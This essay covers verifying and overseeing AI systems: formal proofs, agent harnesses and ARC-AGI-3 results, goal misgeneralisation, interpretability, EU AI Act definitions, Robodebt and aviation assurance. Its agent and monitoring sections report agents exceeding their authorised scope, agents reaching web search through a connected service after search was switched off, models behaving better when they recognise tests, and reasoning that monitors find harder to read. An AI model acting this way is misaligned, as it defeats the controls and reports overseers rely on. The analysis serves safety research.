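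It is hard to find any limits for social systems that are both safe and useful. A chatbot produces text, and the effects of that text depend on what readers do next. A range wide enough to cover everything a person might do after reading a message would include nearly every harm, so the chatbot could pass the check only by sending nothing. The proposal therefore suits an AI that controls the gates of a dam much better than one that talks to people. Proponents could accept this restriction and use powerful AI mainly for tasks whose results someone can check, but that would mean giving up many of the products that companies now sell.

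World models can also become wrong after deployment. One answer is to monitor their assumptions while the system runs. If a gauge records an inflow of 4, the system can detect immediately that the dam's model has failed and switch to a simple fallback, such as opening the gates fully and calling an engineer. Like the monitors that Zheng and colleagues recommend, this approach depends on a safe fallback and an early warning.

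### Can anyone specify harm?

The dam's specification is also incomplete. A controller could obey it by keeping the gates fully open all year, which would empty the lake and cut off a town's water supply. The engineers could add a minimum water level, then might discover that sudden releases endanger people swimming downstream and add a limit on how fast the release can change. Marra and colleagues warn more generally that a model may provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user wanted. A system can also meet the specification through a reasoning shortcut, by attaching the wrong meaning to its terms.

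Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a specification need only rule out the harms that matter for a particular use, and that even a partial one is useful. They do not claim that anyone can write down everything people value. A written specification also has an advantage over a trained preference because people can read, criticise and reuse it. After an accident, engineers can add the missing condition and prove the system safe again.

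That reply is strongest for systems whose accidents are small and frequent enough to learn from. It is weaker for the catastrophic risks that motivated the proposal, since people may get only one chance to discover what the specification left out. A more capable AI is also more likely to meet the written conditions in a way nobody thought of. The experience with Lean is a reason to be less optimistic, because specialists could not keep a few hundred school-level problems free of mistranslation, even though those problems had exact answers.

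### Do the proofs scale?

Proofs about the inside of a neural network quickly come to require too much computation, as happened with the collision-avoidance networks, and language models are millions of times larger. Generate-and-check avoids much of this problem. Lean does not examine AlphaProof's weights, and the dam's proof does not involve the controller's. In both cases, the proof is about the network's output, so a larger network does not make it harder.

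A more complicated task does make the proof harder. The dam has one state variable, and its proof takes two lines. A proof about a national electricity grid would have to cover thousands of interacting components over many hours. Marra and colleagues note that looking further ahead can greatly increase the computation a shield requires, and that calculating exact probabilities is especially demanding. When full certification is not feasible, they suggest proving an upper limit on the probability of failure, certifying single components, or giving a guarantee that holds only under stated operating conditions. They consider it an open question when guarantees about separate components combine into a guarantee about the whole system.

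In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of C, and the project took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent building tools and libraries. At that rate, nobody could verify the millions of lines in an ordinary software product.

AI may change this calculation more than any other part of the proposal. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* cites a report that an AI model formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem in Lean in 11 days, a task that a team led by Buzzard had expected to take years. If models can do the same for programs, proofs will take much less work, and people will spend most of their time on specifications.

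The other two objections are also weakest for software. A programming language has exact rules, so the world model can be nearly complete, and properties such as "this program never reads another user's files" are fairly easy to state. Even so, the seL4 team had to assume that the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. An attack that exploits a flaw in the processor could therefore succeed even though the proof is correct.

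## Language-model agents: a learned model inside ordinary program code

A language-model *agent* is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or playing a game, and receives the results. The code around the model, called the harness, is ordinary software that engineers can read, test and sometimes verify, but the model's output determines what the harness does next. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

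### One task through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. In his example, a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file:

| Step | What happens | Learned or written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness assembles a prompt from its general instructions, a list of tools, a description of permissions and the user's request | Written |
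| 2 | The model gives a probability for each possible next *token*, a short piece of text. Ordinary code draws one, adds it to the text and repeats | Learned probabilities, written sampling |
| 3 | The resulting text asks for a tool, here the command `cat README.md`, which displays the file | Learned |
| 4 | The harness checks the request against the permissions, runs the command and adds the result to the prompt | Written |
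| 5 | The model runs again and asks for an edit that adds the diagram, which the harness carries out | Learned request, written execution |
| 6 | The model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request, so the harness stops | Learned message, written stopping rule |

The harness stops because the model has stopped asking for tools. Nothing in the loop checks that the diagram is correct.

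The model's weights don't change during the task, so anything it needs from earlier in the task has to be in the prompt. The harness sends the whole conversation each time, up to the *context window*, the most text the model can process at once. Before a conversation exceeds that limit, Codex *compacts* it into a shorter version, using a written rule to determine when. In early versions the model wrote a summary that users could read, but now OpenAI's servers return a list that includes an encrypted item.

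The model can also generate private reasoning before it replies or requests a tool, and a *reasoning effort* setting controls roughly how much. More computation can also be used to generate several complete answers and pick one. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of being right, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This helps only if something can identify the correct answer, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) notes from earlier research. A proof checker can do that for a theorem, but no comparable checker can tell whether a diagram is clear.

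### One model, two harnesses

Astra's two scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move, and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. To score each level, the number of actions a good human player needed is divided by the number the program needed, and the result is squared. A program that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1 per cent. In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent overall.

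ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's models. It carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write, but not its private reasoning.
- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

These are the scores and costs (rounded to the nearest $100) that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives for each level of reasoning effort:

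| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

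The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, but the gap between the two harnesses is far too large to explain by chance.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth as many output tokens. In the original harness, Sol had to work out the game afresh before every action. That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for only 42 grids at one character per cell.

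OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support OpenAI's main point. Neither comparison gives separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. The high score required both Astra and a harness that preserved its reasoning. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol reached only 38.3 per cent with similar settings, though on a different set of games.

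Sol's results on the public games, all at maximum effort, show how much more a harness can add:

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original harness | 13.3% |
| The same games with reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent, which can write and run code | 89.6% |
| The same agent, told to stop and report when unsure | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script that restarts lost games | 93.3% |
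| An agent with procedures written for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

The limits on the number of actions differed, so the first two scores are not strictly comparable with the others. The script that restarts lost games gives the clearest comparison, because the agent already had instructions to restart a game after losing it. Rodionov moved this rule into ordinary code and told the agent not to restart games itself. Across two models and three effort settings, this closed 34 to 60 per cent of the gap between the general agent and the specialised one. It also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain.

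More information in memory doesn't always help. In a separate maze test, Rodionov gave agents seven practice mazes before the scored one. The practice lowered the average score in all four comparisons with GPT-5.5, but raised it in three of the four with Sol.

A harness can also contain the answers. ARC Prize released one that replays human players' moves and scores 100 per cent on the public games. In a more serious attempt, researchers designed a harness around three games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of a fourth game but left it at 0 on a fifth.

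### Programs that the model writes

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for moving patrols. It then wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Even without code tools, it kept notes in a compact notation, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`, which is part of a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms.

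In a language-model agent, a learned model writes the kind of rules and search programs that people wrote for earlier systems. People can read and test these programs, but the model may write different ones for the next task. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which the model can also store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt. The developers' original code then describes only part of the system that finishes the task.

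### Why a safety evaluation must name the whole system

Suppose a company will release a model only if it scores below 50 per cent on a test of some dangerous skill. If Astra's results on that test matched its ARC-AGI-3 results, the same weights would qualify for release with a score of 38.6 per cent at medium effort in the Standard harness, but not with a score of 98.4 per cent in the Provider Adapter.

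A useful report must therefore name the model version, the reasoning effort, what the harness stores in memory, the tools, the permissions, any monitors, and the limits on time and cost. The choice of harness depends on the claim being tested. To show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, evaluators need the best harness a determined user could build, though someone may build a better one after the test. To predict how a product will behave, they need the harness its customers will use. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms.

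### From written goals to learned goals

Remote Agent's goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours, were entries in a file. Early arguments about dangerous AI often assumed explicit goals like these. Omohundro (*The Basic AI Drives*, 2008) argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers prevented this. Even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off. Bostrom (*Superintelligence*, 2014) argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. Both arguments can apply to learned systems, and Bostrom discussed machines that learn their values, but much of the debate was about which goal to write down.

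In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) considered systems that acquire their goals in training. Training searches for weights that score well on some measure. The resulting network might search internally for ways to achieve a goal of its own, but that goal only has to produce good scores on the training cases, so the network can learn the wrong goal even if people choose the right measure. The paper also described a worse possibility, theoretical at the time, in which a model with a different goal behaves well during training to avoid being changed.

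Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed a much simpler failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

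This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system's skill carries over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike the boat race's, but the training levels gave no way to tell "get the coin" from "go to the right", much as the traffic scenes gave no way to tell a pedestrian from a red light. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. The experiment doesn't show that the agent had an internal goal, because a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

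Language models learn from such varied material that it is hard to list the goals or habits that would fit it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code written without any warning to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The model had learned something broader than how to write bad code, and what it learned depended on the context of the examples. But it still answered most questions normally, so the result is weak evidence for a stable harmful goal.

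Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026. OpenAI responded to one incident with a new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

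That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. A score of zero on a limited number of cases also cannot rule out rare violations. By the same arithmetic as for Uber's test miles, 300 cases without a violation would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that violations occur in less than about 1 per cent of similar cases.

### Looking inside the model

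*Interpretability* research examines a model's internal activity to try to find out why it behaved well, which behavioural tests can't show. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. They approximated parts of the network with units called *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

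As with the interventions on chess networks, this is good evidence of planning because the line changed when the researchers changed the plan. But the method gave the Anthropic researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt took hours of work, and an agent can make hundreds of tool requests in one task.

Later in 2025, Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal features related to recognising tests, and when they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test. Researchers could use interpretability to find this problem, but not to predict how the model would behave in every real situation.

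### Reading the written reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing its features, and a second model can check the text while the agent works. But the text may not describe the real computation. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had combined an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

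A monitor can work from an incomplete account of the computation if it contains enough evidence to reveal misbehaviour. The system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* defines *monitorability* as the extent to which the reasoning contains such evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper in mid-2025 that called monitoring a model's reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard. A year later, OpenAI found in its own tests a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

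OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But fewer violations don't guarantee fewer undetected ones. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 9 of them. If a new model misbehaves in only 4 but the monitor catches 2, undetected violations rise from 1 to 2.

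Design changes could make the reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing it out. Several safety experts worried more about other companies taking the technique further than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

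The harness also affects how much outside evaluators can inspect. In the Standard harness, they can read the notes that the model carries forward. The system with the Provider Adapter performs better, but it also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

### Permissions in text and in code

Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a model to comply and enforcing compliance. Training and instructions encourage compliance, while code can enforce it by rejecting a forbidden action. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent* gives an example from the ARC-AGI-3 harness, where a click must have whole-number coordinates from 0 to 63, so the model cannot click outside the grid, whatever it writes.

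Codex uses both methods. The prompt includes instructions on which folders the model may change and when to ask the user, and a *sandbox* restricts what the model's commands can do. But Bolin explains that this sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

Rodionov found a gap of this kind in his experiments. He had switched off Codex's web search so that agents could not look up answers, but another connected service could still search the web. The agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. He excluded every group of runs that contained an attempt, and later switched off the service. Even permissions without gaps can't prevent harm through allowed actions, since an agent with permission to edit a file can damage it.

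### Safety cases

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for developers of the most capable models. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes Anthropic's commitment to "develop an affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote that policy in 2026.

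A case for a coding agent might claim that it will not send customers' data outside the company. The argument could have three parts:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach the data | Review or verification of the sandbox and network rules | A connected tool that the sandbox does not cover |
| It would not send the data if it could | Behavioural tests in the same harness | A new situation, or a model that recognises the tests |
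| A monitor would stop an attempt | Measured detection rates | Reasoning that reveals less than it did in the tests |

The claim about access is the easiest to support, because it concerns written code and holds whatever the model tries to do. But many useful agents need access to sensitive data, and for them the case has to rely more on the model's behaviour and the monitor. The three claims can also fail together, because a new model might be worse at respecting limits, better at finding gaps in the sandbox and harder to monitor. Multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent could therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

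## What EU law and safety standards count as AI

Developers usually write a safety case because a law, a customer or a company policy requires one. The main such law in the European Union is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties apply only to an "AI system", so those duties don't cover a program outside the definition, even if it does the same job and causes the same harm. Lawmakers therefore had to decide which programs count as AI, although researchers have never agreed on this.

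### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its first version in April 2021. It defined an AI system as software that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people, using at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
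- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Critics objected that the third group covered a lot of ordinary software, since even a spreadsheet that fits a trend line uses a statistical approach. In 2022 the member states' governments cut the list to the first two groups. The European Parliament preferred wording close to the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Many governments already used that definition, and the final law largely follows it.

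Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations, decisions or new content. The system must have some autonomy, it may adapt after deployment, and its outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The OECD's definition, revised in November 2023, has almost the same core, but it mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary. This makes little practical difference, because the AI Act doesn't require a system to adapt.

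The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. Most of them exclude very little. A payroll program, for example, runs on a machine, has an objective, calculates each person's pay without anyone controlling the result, and changes bank balances. Whether it counts as AI therefore depends on whether it "infers".

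Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, is meant to clarify that word. It excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that enable inference, and these include classic expert systems such as MYCIN, whose rules were all written by people. The legal blog Data Protection Report points out this contradiction and argues that the guidelines magnified it.

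The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but its definition of an AI system does not seem to have changed. The proposal, which the UK Government's *EM on proposal to amend EU regulations on AI rules* describes as a simplification, did not change the definition in Article 3(1). The final law entered into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review, it mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, and added bans on certain AI-generated images.

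### In or out under the guidelines

The European Commission published the guidelines in draft in February 2025 and in final form that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines also warn against applying the definition mechanically. Their examples are still the best available indication of where regulators might draw the line:

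| System | Counts as AI? | Reason in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Early expert systems for medical diagnosis | Yes (paragraph 39) | They draw conclusions from knowledge that experts encoded |
| "Certain non-AI medical device expert systems" | No (paragraph 55) | Such systems typically use predefined rules or historical or scientific data, and can't handle very complex situations |
| Search and optimisation methods | Yes (paragraph 39) | They are logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
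| A chess program using minimax and a heuristic evaluation function | No (paragraph 48) | It applies predefined rules and needs no prior learning from data |
| A learned model that speeds up an established optimisation method | No (paragraph 42) | It can infer, but does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
| Predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | No (paragraph 50) | A basic statistical rule gives the same performance |

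Paragraphs 39 and 48 are hard to reconcile. Minimax is a search method, so the chess program belongs in a category that paragraph 39 includes. The guidelines exclude it partly because it doesn't learn from data, but expert systems, which paragraph 39 also includes, don't learn from data either. By the guidelines' reasoning, Deep Blue would not be AI and AlphaZero would be. That division, though many people might now accept it, doesn't follow from the word "infers", because Deep Blue worked out moves that nobody had written down.

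One possible distinction is between a program that carries out written instructions and one that has a separate engine to draw conclusions from written knowledge. It would put the payroll program outside the definition and MYCIN inside it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws a similar line in its guidance. But this distinction would also put minimax inside the definition, because the search is separate from the rules of chess, so it can't justify paragraph 48.

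Paragraph 42 excludes machine-learning models that approximate functions in an optimisation problem without losing performance. Read literally, it could exclude the neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which approximate a table of minimised costs, even though researchers found that these networks can cause collisions. The European Commission's own examples are less worrying. They are a learned model of cloud behaviour that speeds up a weather forecast and a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth.

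### Objections, and the case for a narrower scope

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 2025) made three objections the day after the draft guidelines appeared. The passages it quotes are also in the final text.

The first concerns *logistic regression*, a standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome. Suppose a lender fits such a model to past loans and gets this formula, with invented numbers, where *m* is the number of payments an applicant has missed:

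probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −2 + 0.8m

An applicant with no missed payments has a 12 per cent chance of default, and one with three has a 60 per cent chance. People chose the input, but the two numbers came from the data, so this is a small example of machine learning. A neural network with a single unit can do the same calculation.

Paragraph 42 mentions linear and logistic regression while excluding systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods. Data Protection Report took this as a sign that regression itself might be excluded, which the financial industry would welcome because it uses these methods for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. ICCL reads the exclusion as covering only the improvement of mathematical optimisation, and considers a model that helps decide who gets a public benefit to be AI. Paragraph 45 favours ICCL's reading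 because it distinguishes between improving a system's computational performance and adjusting its decision-making model. But a lender's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite until a court rules.

ICCL's second objection is that the guidelines contradict the law. According to recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but according to paragraph 42 of the guidelines, some models can infer without going beyond it. ICCL's third objection is to the guidelines' reasons for excluding systems. The guidelines treat long use as an indication that a system only does basic data processing, and exclude some machine learning because of its simple performance. ICCL calls the first reason "bizarre", since the age of a method doesn't affect what it does.

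There is still a reasonable case for a narrow definition. Data Protection Report suggests that the emphasis on age may reflect the AI Act's purpose of dealing with new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. Auditors can read a short formula or a list of rules, whereas many of the Act's duties were designed for systems that nobody can read. Other laws also apply to simple programs. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, whatever the technique.

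However, a broad definition would place very little burden on harmless programs. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any requirements under the Act, because most of its rules apply only to prohibited, high-risk and certain other uses. The definition therefore matters mostly for simple programs in high-risk uses, and Australia offers a large-scale example of what such a program can do.

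### Robodebt: a harmful average

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office held records of what employers had paid them, often only as a total for the year. Robodebt compared the two. If they didn't match, the person was asked to explain the difference. If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply old payslips, Robodebt spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

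Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the full benefit be $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The person earned nothing while claiming, so $600 was correct. But the year's earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 over 26 fortnights, and the calculation goes as follows:

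- Benefit at the average income: 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150
- Apparent overpayment each fortnight: 600 − 150 = $450
- Apparent debt: 13 × 450 = $5,850

The person gets a demand for $5,850 despite owing nothing. The method gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has changed. The error therefore mainly affected people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work.

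The Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Social security law required the government to establish what people had earned in each fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not comply. The government went ahead anyway and made people disprove debts it had not established. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

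The Robodebt program carried out its instructions correctly, without learning, searching or reasoning over a knowledge base. A clerk could have worked out any of its debts with a calculator. The harm came from applying a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, usually without anyone checking the result.

### Which duties would have applied

Under the EU guidelines, Robodebt would almost certainly not be AI. Paragraph 46 excludes software that follows fixed rules written by people, and paragraphs 49 to 51 treat averages as too simple to count. Yet the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, which is exactly what Robodebt did. If the definition had depended on a system's effect on people, the high-risk duties would have applied:

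| Duty for high-risk systems | What it would have required of Robodebt |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify whom the method could harm, such as people with irregular earnings |
| Accuracy | Compare averaged debts with debts calculated from real payslips |
| Human oversight | Give staff the knowledge and authority to reject a debt |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Consider the consequences for recipients before the first use |
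| Explanation to those affected | Tell people what part the system had played in the claim against them |

Comparing a few hundred averaged debts with payslips would have exposed the fault. The duty on data quality would have helped less, because it applies mainly to data used to train models.

A definition based on techniques could have covered Robodebt only if its list of techniques was very long. The 2021 draft of the AI Act included "statistical approaches", and an average is a statistic, so a court might have accepted that Robodebt was AI. But by the same reasoning, any program that calculates an average would be AI.

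These duties might not have stopped the scheme, because the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including benefits, and the Australian government had already disregarded its lawyers' advice. An effect-based definition needs a threshold, or it would cover every tax calculator. Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal departments applies to any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, including rule-based systems, and sets heavier duties for decisions with greater impact.

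The Royal Commission similarly made recommendations that do not depend on whether a program is AI. It recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to a review, a plain explanation of how each process works, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. Data Protection Report gives companies comparable advice for practical reasons, suggesting that they check whether a use is prohibited or high-risk before checking whether the tool is an AI system.

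### Aviation: different evidence for different techniques

Technique matters more when someone has to show that a system is safe. The AI Act leaves the detailed rules for aircraft to aviation law, but those rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published in November 2025.

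Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* explains that EASA's proposal begins with supervised machine learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers, and unsupervised machine learning, in which the program looks for patterns without them. EASA will address reinforcement learning and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems later. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not those that operate with little or no human involvement.

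Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aerospace companies, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why aviation engineers can't simply apply their existing software standards to a neural network. Under those standards, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight to one. Engineers also measure *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. If a program contains a special instruction for altitudes below 1,000 feet and every test takes place at 5,000 feet, the coverage measurement shows that the instruction hasn't been tested. In a neural network, every unit takes part in every calculation, so a single test can give 100 per cent coverage without showing what remains untested.

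EASA's answer is *learning assurance*. This means planned work to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model performs well enough on new and slightly altered inputs. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the main steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the conditions of use, such as daylight, paved runways and a minimum visibility.
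2. They collect images that cover those conditions, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. They train the network before it enters service, and record the data and settings behind each version.
4. They measure its performance on images it has never seen, including difficult ones, and estimate how well this will carry over to new images.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
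6. They test the finished component as part of the whole system.

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements down one side and the matching tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, so EASA calls the result a W.

The estimate in step 4 can be a mathematical bound. If a network gets a share *ê* of *n* independent test images wrong, then with 95 per cent confidence its true error rate is below:

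ê + √(3 / 2n)

An error rate of 1 per cent on 10,000 test images gives an upper limit of about 2.2 per cent on the true error rate. Reducing the margin between the two from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million images. The limit also assumes that the aircraft will meet the same mixture of scenes as the test set, so it does not hold under distribution shift. This is why EASA requires monitoring in service and a precise definition of the conditions of use.

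EASA recognises that this evidence is weaker than what it gets for conventional software. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will not at first accept machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, where a failure could have the most serious consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration has instead started from individual applications, such as a small neural network by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude and replaces a slower conventional calculation. Paragraph 42 of the EU guidelines might exclude a network like this from the definition of AI, but the company still had to document the network's training data, design and tests.

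In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a further concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present. According to mefby, assuring a knowledge-based system shifts attention to whether its knowledge is correct, complete and representative. ONCOCIN's checker could help with completeness but not correctness.

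The categories are not always clear. Waller's slides on EASA's work, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, give language models as an example of hybrid AI, although a language model on its own is a neural network. EASA also makes an exception that applies regardless of technique, under which a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The same principle lets mathematicians accept a proof from an unreliable model.

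### TR 5469: classes based on the available evidence

International standards bodies have tried to avoid some of these problems by classifying a technology according to how well engineers can check it. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), concerns *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a device that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. Established standards in this field generally don't cover AI, and some forbid its use.

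The report sorts AI technologies into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and check the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would provide the necessary evidence.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods would provide it.

A learned model can be in Class I. For example, engineers might use measurements to fit a spring's stiffness, the single number that relates its stretch to its force. Because physics supplies the formula, they can check the model completely over the range in which they will use it. No such formula exists for recognising a person in a camera image, and engineers can't list every way a person might look. A network for that task would be in Class II if testing, monitoring and other methods could together provide enough evidence, and otherwise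 in Class III.

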